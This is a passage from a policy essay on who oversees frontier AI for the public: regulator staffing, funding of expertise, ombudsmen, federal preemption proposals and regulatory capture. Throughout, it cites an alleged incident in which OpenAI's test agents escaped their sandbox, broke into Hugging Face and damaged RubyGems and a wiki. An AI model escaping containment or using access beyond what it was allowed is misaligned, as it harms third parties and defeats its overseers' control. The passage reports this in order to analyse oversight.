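The testing order California wants would probably cost OpenAI far more than the lower totals in the table. The state's claim for profits from the alleged misconduct is harder to value, because a judge would have to work out how much of OpenAI's income, if any, came from testing models carelessly.

### Who has the engineers?

Europe has given the strongest powers over frontier models to a small team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the unit of the Commission's AI Office that evaluates the most advanced models. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, gives 37. The Commission gave a slightly higher figure to a member of the European Parliament, saying that over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff were in the safety unit, and that most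 of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is hiring more slowly than that. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people in total, with about 40 more posts due in 2027.

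The posts are hard to fill because EU pay scales are rigid and AI companies pay much more, Dagens PS reports. According to tportal, the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office still lacked a lead scientific adviser. But the office had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds, and some of the safety unit's early staff came from Oxford, Google and AISI. A few well-qualified people will therefore accept the lower pay.

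AISI has more staff than the AI Office but no powers of compulsion. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote when the AI Office was smaller that the British institute had more than 150 staff, against about 30 in Brussels who worked specifically on the AI Act. This comparison overstates Britain's advantage, because AISI also does research unrelated to enforcing a law. In 2025 AISI gave its budget as £66 million a year, which helps explain how it could build simulated company networks for its tests.

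Less public information is available about CAISI's size. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, recommends that Congress make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive salaries. The blueprint would give OpenAI a stronger examiner but limit what that examiner could do.

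The attorneys general have lawyers, and the California Department of Justice lists eight under Bonta's name on its complaint against OpenAI. The department may also have technical advisers, whom a complaint doesn't name. Its budget is more than $1 billion, but that also pays for criminal appeals, gun records, environmental cases and much else. Eight lawyers can manage a large case, but they can't read the logs of several hundred agents and judge whether the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agents, was badly built.

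AI could do some of this reading, as it did in METR's review of GPT-5. A small office could have a model sort a million log entries and mark the suspicious ones for an engineer. But the best models belong to the companies under investigation. If an attorney general sent OpenAI's confidential logs to a rival's model, that would disclose them to a competitor. Using OpenAI's own model would mean trusting the defendant's product to find the defendant's mistakes. A model that runs on the state's own computers avoids both problems, though it may be weaker.

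### Four ways to pay for expertise

An office that hires its own engineers keeps what they learn. By its third case against the same developer, it knows what the company's logs look like and which questions the company's lawyers avoid. The office also depends on whoever sets its budget, and California's income depends on AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state's AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a legislature that wants to keep the industry happy could quietly refuse to pay for engineers. The engineers may also hope to work for a developer later, and requiring them to wait a year or two first would put off some good applicants.

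If the company pays for outside experts, they cost the taxpayer nothing and can start at once. But the company may also limit their work, as in OpenAI's memorandum with California, which covers experts only for certain corporate changes. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the firms whose debt they rated (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). A levy that every developer pays in advance is safer than a bill for each investigation, because a company can't reduce what it pays by being uncooperative. Illinois will charge large developers fees and assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The state still has to pick the experts, and many of the best have worked for a developer or want to.

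States can also share the cost. A $3 million technical team would cost 15 states $200,000 each. But a state that pays nothing still benefits when OpenAI fixes its testing, so governments face Olson's free-rider problem too. The members of the coalition that wrote to OpenAI in August did not pool their later work. Alabama, one of them, issued its own subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

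Party politics can also break up a coalition. The National Association of Attorneys General coordinates work among the states, but several Republican attorneys general left it in 2021 and 2022, complaining of political bias and of how it handled settlement money. A coalition can more easily stay independent of the company, since OpenAI can't pressure 15 states by threatening to move its headquarters. But a few lead states may negotiate for everyone, and the others may sign a deal without examining the evidence behind it.

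The last method is to hire a private law firm for a share of whatever the state wins. States did this in the 1990s against the tobacco companies, which agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. A firm can put dozens of lawyers and several experts on a case, and the public pays nothing if the firm loses.

The firm's interest can differ from the public's, though. Suppose the firm gets 20% of any money, and OpenAI offers either $100 million with no change to its testing or $20 million with five years of outside audits. The firm would earn $20 million from the first offer and $4 million from the second, although the second may protect the public better. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), part of the lead paint litigation, California's Supreme Court allowed such arrangements only if government lawyers keep control of the case, including the decision to settle.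 That helps, but a government lawyer without technical advice may still rely on the firm's opinion of an audit's value.

Contingency fees also encourage firms to favor cases about harm that has already happened. A firm would work for a fifth of a large judgment over harm to children. But a fifth of a $400,000 recovery over dangerous testing is $80,000, which would not pay for the experts, so a state that sues over such testing will probably have to spend its own money.

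### What would a new body have added in the Hugging Face dispute?

Hugging Face had the engineers to find the intruders itself, but some of the other alleged targets were less equipped. According to EconoTimes, the state alleges that in May and June 2026 OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of free software, and made roughly 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki. RubyGems had to stop accepting new accounts for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages.

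**An ombudsman** could have helped people like these. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed an AI ombudsman in 2023. A volunteer who runs a wiki and has no money for a lawyer could have complained for free in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But the volunteer would have seen only strange edits from unknown accounts, so the ombudsman would have needed the power to ask every frontier developer whether its agents had been on that site that week. OpenAI might have answered no in good faith, since by its own account it learned of the July break-in only from Hugging Face. An ombudsman can resolve a complaint only if the developer keeps good logs and checks them.

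A complaint line would have had the same gap, but it could have brought the reports together. *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a single online portal for all 50 states, possibly run by the National Association of Attorneys General. It would collect both good and bad experiences, because otherwise officials would hear only from the angriest customers. Frazier accepts that the people who write in may not resemble the public, and that someone has to weed out fake reports and remove personal details before publishing anything.

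The portal is meant for people who use AI tools, and the owner of a damaged wiki may never have used one. It would still work for these owners if the form had a box for "something automated did this to my site". One odd report means little, but five in a month might have led an analyst to call the developers. Illinois is about to try something similar. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, the state's emergency agency must set up a reporting mechanism for the public as well as developers. Complainants could not require a follow-up, because each attorney general decides whether to pursue a report.

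An advocate would have been most useful after July, but only if there had been a proceeding to join. If the law had required OpenAI to explain the break-in to a regulator at a hearing, the advocate could have asked for the full list of losses of control, hired an engineer to read the logs, and questioned whoever approved the test. California has had to sue to try to get the same information. The EU could make a fairly small change, letting an advocate bound by a confidentiality order respond to the written reply that a company files before the Commission fines it.

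The advocate's office need not be large. Twelve people at an average cost of $250,000 each, plus $2 million for tests and outside experts, would come to $5 million a year. Florida's utility advocate worked with about that many staff, and OpenAI takes in that much revenue about every 66 minutes. Developers would bear a larger cost in answering the advocate's questions, and they would reasonably want a limit on how many it could ask.

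**An industry-funded self-regulator** is the design closest to becoming law. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by American stockbrokers, that makes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nguyen and colleagues report that three days later the White House was reviewing a proposal also based on FINRA. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling it in the United States.

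A review before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing one of their two models. The body would have helped only if it could also inspect models inside the company, for example by setting sandbox rules and checking that developers followed them. Nguyen and colleagues want this access written into the funding agreement, so that a developer can't withdraw either the access or the funding alone. The body would at least have money and could pay salaries closer to the industry's. But its independence would be weakest on the hardest part of the Hugging Face case, because it would have had to discipline one of its few large funders.

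FINRA reduces this risk by having more public than industry governors on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this protection may not last, because the public members' interests can shift over time. They want neutral funders, not AI companies, to pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Small investors also have an Investor Advocate at the SEC, a post that Congress created in 2010 and the SEC first filled in 2014. The Investor Advocate helps them with problems involving FINRA, recommends changes to its rules and reports to Congress. An AI version of FINRA without a similar office would lack the one official whose job is to take the customers' side.

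### Where the federal proposals leave the public

Three proposals from the summer of 2026 divide the work differently.

| | OpenAI | Americans for Responsible Innovation | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, plus private assessors that it certifies | Government examiners, joined later by accredited private ones | A body that developers pay for |
| Power to stop a model | None for the tester | Emergency order for 72 hours, then a judge decides | Review could become a condition of release |
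| Stricter state laws on frontier risks | Overridden | Allowed | Undecided |
| Public's part | Reads published findings | Reads safety frameworks and a yearly summary | Reserved seats, if Nguyen and colleagues prevail |

In OpenAI's version, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes but would not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In a commentary on the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the evaluation requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. Khan also notes that because there are roughly five frontier developers, a government team could do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors.

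The blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026 would require companies to report serious incidents "involving deployed models". Read narrowly, that might not have covered the Hugging Face case weeks later, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. OpenAI also proposes regular outside assessments of how developers use and monitor their most capable models internally, which could have caught weak monitoring earlier.

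The blueprint would override state laws that deal with "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan expects years of litigation over what that phrase covers. The override would certainly threaten SB 53, and OpenAI could argue that it also covers California's nuisance claim, because that claim asks a judge to regulate how a company tests its models. Khan worries most that Congress can cancel state laws in a day while CAISI may need years to develop its tests, and that neither system would protect anyone in between. OpenAI still has a fair case for a single national rule, since a model released in one state is available in all of them, and 50 different testing rules would waste the time of scarce engineers.

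Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the government much more power. Federal examiners would inspect each large developer from the start, including the models it uses only in-house. A whistleblower's report or an incident could trigger an extra examination. In an emergency, a senior official could halt development immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was occurring or imminent.

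After the Hugging Face incident, such an order could have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests the same week, while the examiners read the logs. Keeping the order in force might have been harder, because nobody had died and the government would have had to show that the next escape was likely to be much worse.

The blueprint gives roles to the government, the developers and accredited private examiners, and independent research would inform the standards. A campaign group or a state's consumer advocate would have no right to see an examiner's findings or request an examination. Much of what the developers file would be confidential, for good security reasons, so the public would rely on federal officials to act on it. Stricter state laws would remain in force, so an attorney general could still investigate if those officials did nothing.

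Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Anthropic is closer to the advocacy group than to OpenAI on this power. Of these plans, only Nguyen and colleagues' would reserve board seats for public-interest organisations and protect money for testing effects on people's rights, such as privacy. Those seats would let the organisations vote on the board's decisions, but they would still need their own engineers to judge whether a test was any good.

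## Who checks that the representatives serve the public?

An office with subpoena power, engineers and a steady income can still use them to serve the wrong interests. It may favour the loudest part of the public, its officials' re-election, its donors or even the company it is supposed to watch.

### Which public?

In the earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident gave 30 million bystanders a combined expected loss of $90 million. If another month of testing halved the chance, it would cut that loss by $45 million, but 50 million users would each lose about $1 of benefit by waiting, or $50 million in all. These totals are so close that an honest representative could argue for either side. The users know what they are missing and can complain, while the bystanders may not know they are at risk, so an office that relies on complaints will hear mostly from users.

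The same conflict can arise within one group. Florida has asked a judge to make ChatGPT unavailable to minors while its lawsuit continues. That would protect some teenagers from a chatbot that might harm them but take a tool away from others who use it for schoolwork, and none of these teenagers can vote.

One answer is to give each office a narrow brief. If one advocate spoke for users and another for bystanders, they would have to argue with each other in front of a regulator. The regulator would then choose between their positions and give reasons, whereas a single office would make that choice in private.

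People abroad can't vote in California, even though the state's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's agents entered Australian government websites. Australians would still benefit if California won an order for safer testing, because agents that can't get out of a laboratory can't reach Australian websites. They would gain nothing from a settlement in which OpenAI only paid California or promised to keep jobs there.

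Some countries have appointed an official to speak for people not yet born. A 2015 law created the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, who can review whether public bodies consider long-term needs. These bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner can't block their decisions. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway across wetlands near Newport. A planning inspector supported the road, but the Welsh first minister rejected it in 2019, citing its cost and the damage to the environment. It's therefore hard to say how much Howe's opposition mattered.

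Israel and Hungary gave their commissioners for future generations more power, but neither office lasted. From 2001, Israel's commissioner could demand information from ministries and ask for time to comment on a bill. Parliament let the post lapse after its first holder's term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner, who started work in 2008, could investigate complaints and intervene in court. In 2012, the government folded the post into the general ombudsman's office with weaker powers. Such an office can delay a government, and it has few voters to defend it because the people it represents don't exist yet.

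### Votes and headlines

In most states, voters elect the attorney general, so they can remove a bad one, but elections also give the attorney general a reason to prefer cases that attract attention. California Attorney General Bonta's office titled the announcement of its lawsuit *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Press releases can also be careless. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the model that attacked Hugging Face, when the agents had escaped from an internal test. Lawyers have to be more careful in a complaint, because the other side will check it.

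The timing of recent lawsuits is mixed evidence on whether attorneys general sue mainly to win votes. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, 20 days before the midterms, and six of them were about to elect an attorney general. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued 13 days after the election. Timing is also weak evidence of whether a case is sound, since a judge can throw out a weak case whenever the state files it.

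Partisanship is easier to see in who signs with whom.

| 2026 | Attorneys general | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June | 42, from both parties | Subpoenaed OpenAI |
| August | 15 Republicans | Told OpenAI to keep its records and stop the tests that led to the break-in |
| September | 26, mostly Democrats | Asked Congress to regulate AI and leave state laws in place |
| October | Seven Republicans and one Democrat | Sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's design |

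*GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) presented the August letter as a Republican initiative. The September group called itself bipartisan, but Oklahoma is the only state on both lists of signatories (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). Still, both groups were worried about the same break-in and wanted safer testing. Republican and Democratic attorneys general have also worked together to protect their own powers. *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC To Refrain From Preempting State AI Laws* (Cozen O'Connor, 2026) describes how 23 of them told the Federal Communications Commission that it had no authority to override state AI laws.

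In November 2026, Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Iowa, Kansas and Texas had signed the Republican letter, and Iowa and Kansas were among the states that sued in October. Whether the new attorneys general continue those cases will be a better test. If they do, that will be good evidence that the cases were about more than party politics.

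### How a watchdog comes to side with the company

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want, because they care more about the rules than the public does and can offer politicians votes and money. This is called capture. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks, and lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so had the most business to lose to trucks.

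A watchdog can also start to favor the company it oversees without being lobbied. It may depend on the company for information, as METR does, or its staff may hope to work there. But when Ed deHaan and three colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers who had worked on civil accounting cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, they found signs that those who later moved to private firms had pursued their cases harder, perhaps to show their skill. They couldn't rule out that some lawyers had gone easy on future employers.

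A settlement can give public officials a financial reason to protect the company they sued. The tobacco companies' payments to the states under their 1998 settlement depend partly on how many cigarettes they sell. In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay about $10 billion in a private lawsuit and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than 30 attorneys general, whose offices had sued the company a few years earlier, asked the judge to lower the bond, and he did.

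California could end up in a similar position, because AI money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but it is harder to know what he would accept in a settlement. If the settlement gave the state a yearly share of OpenAI's revenue, California would profit from the company's growth while it was supposed to be checking whether that growth was too fast to be safe. A fixed payment and a strict testing order would avoid this conflict.

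### Who pays the critics?

OpenAI has repeatedly accused its critics of working for its competitors. It subpoenaed nonprofits in 2025, and in April 2026 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made a bigger accusation in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that Kwon accused Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of colluding against OpenAI. Kwon cited a New Yorker article that said Musk had hired investigators to look into Sam Altman's private life. Musk and Meta did not immediately respond to Russell's newspaper, and the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said only that it was reviewing the letter.

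Some of the history supports Kwon's suspicion. In December 2024, Meta wrote to Bonta to oppose OpenAI's restructuring and endorsed Musk as someone who could represent Californians. In August 2025, OpenAI told a court that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance his $97 billion bid for OpenAI, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed up to it. Meta resisted handing over documents and argued that OpenAI could get them from Musk. But two competitors can want the same thing without a secret agreement, and no published evidence seems to prove there was one.

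A competitor's motive doesn't make its argument wrong either, just as bootleggers' support for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales didn't make the ban better or worse. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between groups with such different motives "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups wanted the ban, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists for moral reasons.

A more useful test is whether a group will also oppose its supposed patron. The four nonprofits that sued in November 2026 named five companies, including Meta and SpaceX's AI division. A group secretly working for Musk or Zuckerberg would be unlikely to sue them. Public First, which takes money from Anthropic, could pass this test by backing a rule that Anthropic opposes.

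OpenAI also claims to defend the public. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Russell that the attacks threatened money meant "to go to the public good". By then OpenAI, Musk, Meta and the campaign groups had all asked the same attorney general to act in the public interest, though each meant something different by it.

### Should each state decide for the nation?

About one in nine Americans live in California, but a developer normally trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule on training also affects people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. President Trump has called for "one Federal Standard" to replace a "patchwork" of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and his administration and its allies in Congress have tried several ways to do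 this.

| Attempt | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Freeze state AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed the freeze, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Have the Justice Department sue states, and withhold some broadband grants from those with "onerous" AI laws | In force, but no court ruling against a state AI law so far |
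| White House framework, March 2026 | Ask Congress to stop states from regulating AI development | A proposal |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Suspend state laws on how developers build models for three years | Its authors split the draft into 11 bills, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Treat some state AI laws as overridden by existing federal law | A draft |
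| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties on frontier developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting | In committee, and one author is rewriting it |

An executive order can't cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that the order, the framework and the draft statement are not statutes. The Justice Department's task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal rules, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

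Pressure has succeeded against state AI legislation where the law hasn't. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's SB 53, and the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so voters don't seem to have held the bill against him.

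The industry's estimate of what state AI laws cost is weak. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, says that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counts 131 state AI laws passed in 2025, but these cover every kind of AI. The three state laws written for frontier developers are very similar, and a company that meets the shortest incident-reporting deadline will meet the other two.

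The industry has a stronger argument where laws contradict each other. Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, cited states that require a service to check its users' ages but restrict the personal information it could use to do so (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts settle direct conflicts under the ordinary rules. Fiefia wants Washington to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

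The states also argue that Congress has left a gap. If it overrides their laws without passing a good one of its own, OpenAI's decisions will affect people in Ohio just as California's rules would have, and Ohioans elect neither OpenAI's leaders nor California's lawmakers. The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress on 24 September wanted expert federal oversight of safety testing, public findings from government investigations of incidents, safety decisions by people free of pressure to maximise profit, and international cooperation to pace AI development. They also wanted Congress to leave state laws alone and let state officials enforce the federal ones.

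Congress could give them most of this without giving up a national standard. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But it would let attorneys general who opt in receive safety reports and seek up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day failure could cost a developer $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53 if a judge treated it as a single violation. General consumer and nuisance laws would remain in force, so California's lawsuit would probably survive.

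The White House framework leaves more doubt. It would also keep general consumer protection laws, but individual states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). California is using a general law to ask a judge to change how OpenAI develops its models, and OpenAI could argue that the framework forbids this.

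In November, Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, proposed changing its override of state laws into a floor, so that stricter state laws would stand. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Democrats will have about 259 and 56 seats. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the earlier Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping override. A floor would answer that objection but do little for companies that want a single set of rules.

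Meanwhile, the president has relied on promises. Five days after the attorneys general wrote to Congress, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed their accord at the White House. The attorneys general had asked for outside testing and public findings, but the companies promised "robust internal controls", CBS News reported. A state could still use that promise, since a company that advertises such controls without having them may be deceiving its customers.

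### Five checks compared

Whoever represents the public, someone else has to be able to see what they are doing and object.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Officials whom voters distrust | Harm to people abroad, children and future generations |
| Published reasons | Weak arguments and hidden trade-offs | Cases that an office quietly drops |
| Court approval of settlements | Deals that plainly favour the company | Agreements that never reach a court, such as OpenAI's memorandum with California |
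| Conflict-of-interest rules | Shares, gifts, donations and job offers | A state's dependence on the industry's taxes |
| Citizens' panels | Experts and officials who have lost touch with the public | Errors in what the experts tell the panel |

Conflict-of-interest rules often follow a scandal. In 2014, Eric Lipton of The New York Times reported that Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster, had withdrawn from a multistate investigation of an energy drink after the maker's lawyer approached him at a conference. Koster defended his decision but weeks later tightened his rules on accepting donations.

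Judges check settlements only lightly. In 2011, Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission and Citigroup because he had too few facts to evaluate it. An appeals court overruled him in 2014, holding that he needed to check only that the deal was fair and reasonable and did not harm the public interest.

Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the federal government must publish a proposed antitrust settlement, explain it, take public comments for 60 days and answer them before a judge decides whether to approve it. California and Delaware could have done something similar when OpenAI restructured, and the coalitions that opposed the deal would have seen the terms before they were final. If California had published its memorandum on 27 October 2025 instead of signing it, a 60-day comment period would have ended on 26 December, just before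 the year-end deadline that OpenAI's lead investor had set.

Members of a citizens' panel aren't running for office and have no donors. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge, recommended in 2017 that the country loosen its ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. Open online votes have done worse. When Facebook asked its roughly one billion users to vote on policy changes in 2012, fewer than 700,000 did.

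Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans. A model's constitution sets out the values and rules its developer trains it to follow. After three months of training, council members would serve for two years and choose three constitutions from those submitted by developers, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three.

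A community that makes up 1% of the population would have no member in a random group of 100 about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), unless the organisers reserved seats for it. The training is a bigger weakness, because experts from government and industry would prepare it, and members who knew little about AI would find it hard to notice what those experts had left out. Letting OpenAI's critics prepare part of the material would help.

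Frazier's council would choose a model's values but have no say over how a developer tests the model, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. A panel could be more useful in a dispute if an attorney general had to show it a proposed settlement and publish the panel's opinion before signing. The members could ask why the state wanted money instead of audits, and they could judge the answer without an engineering degree.
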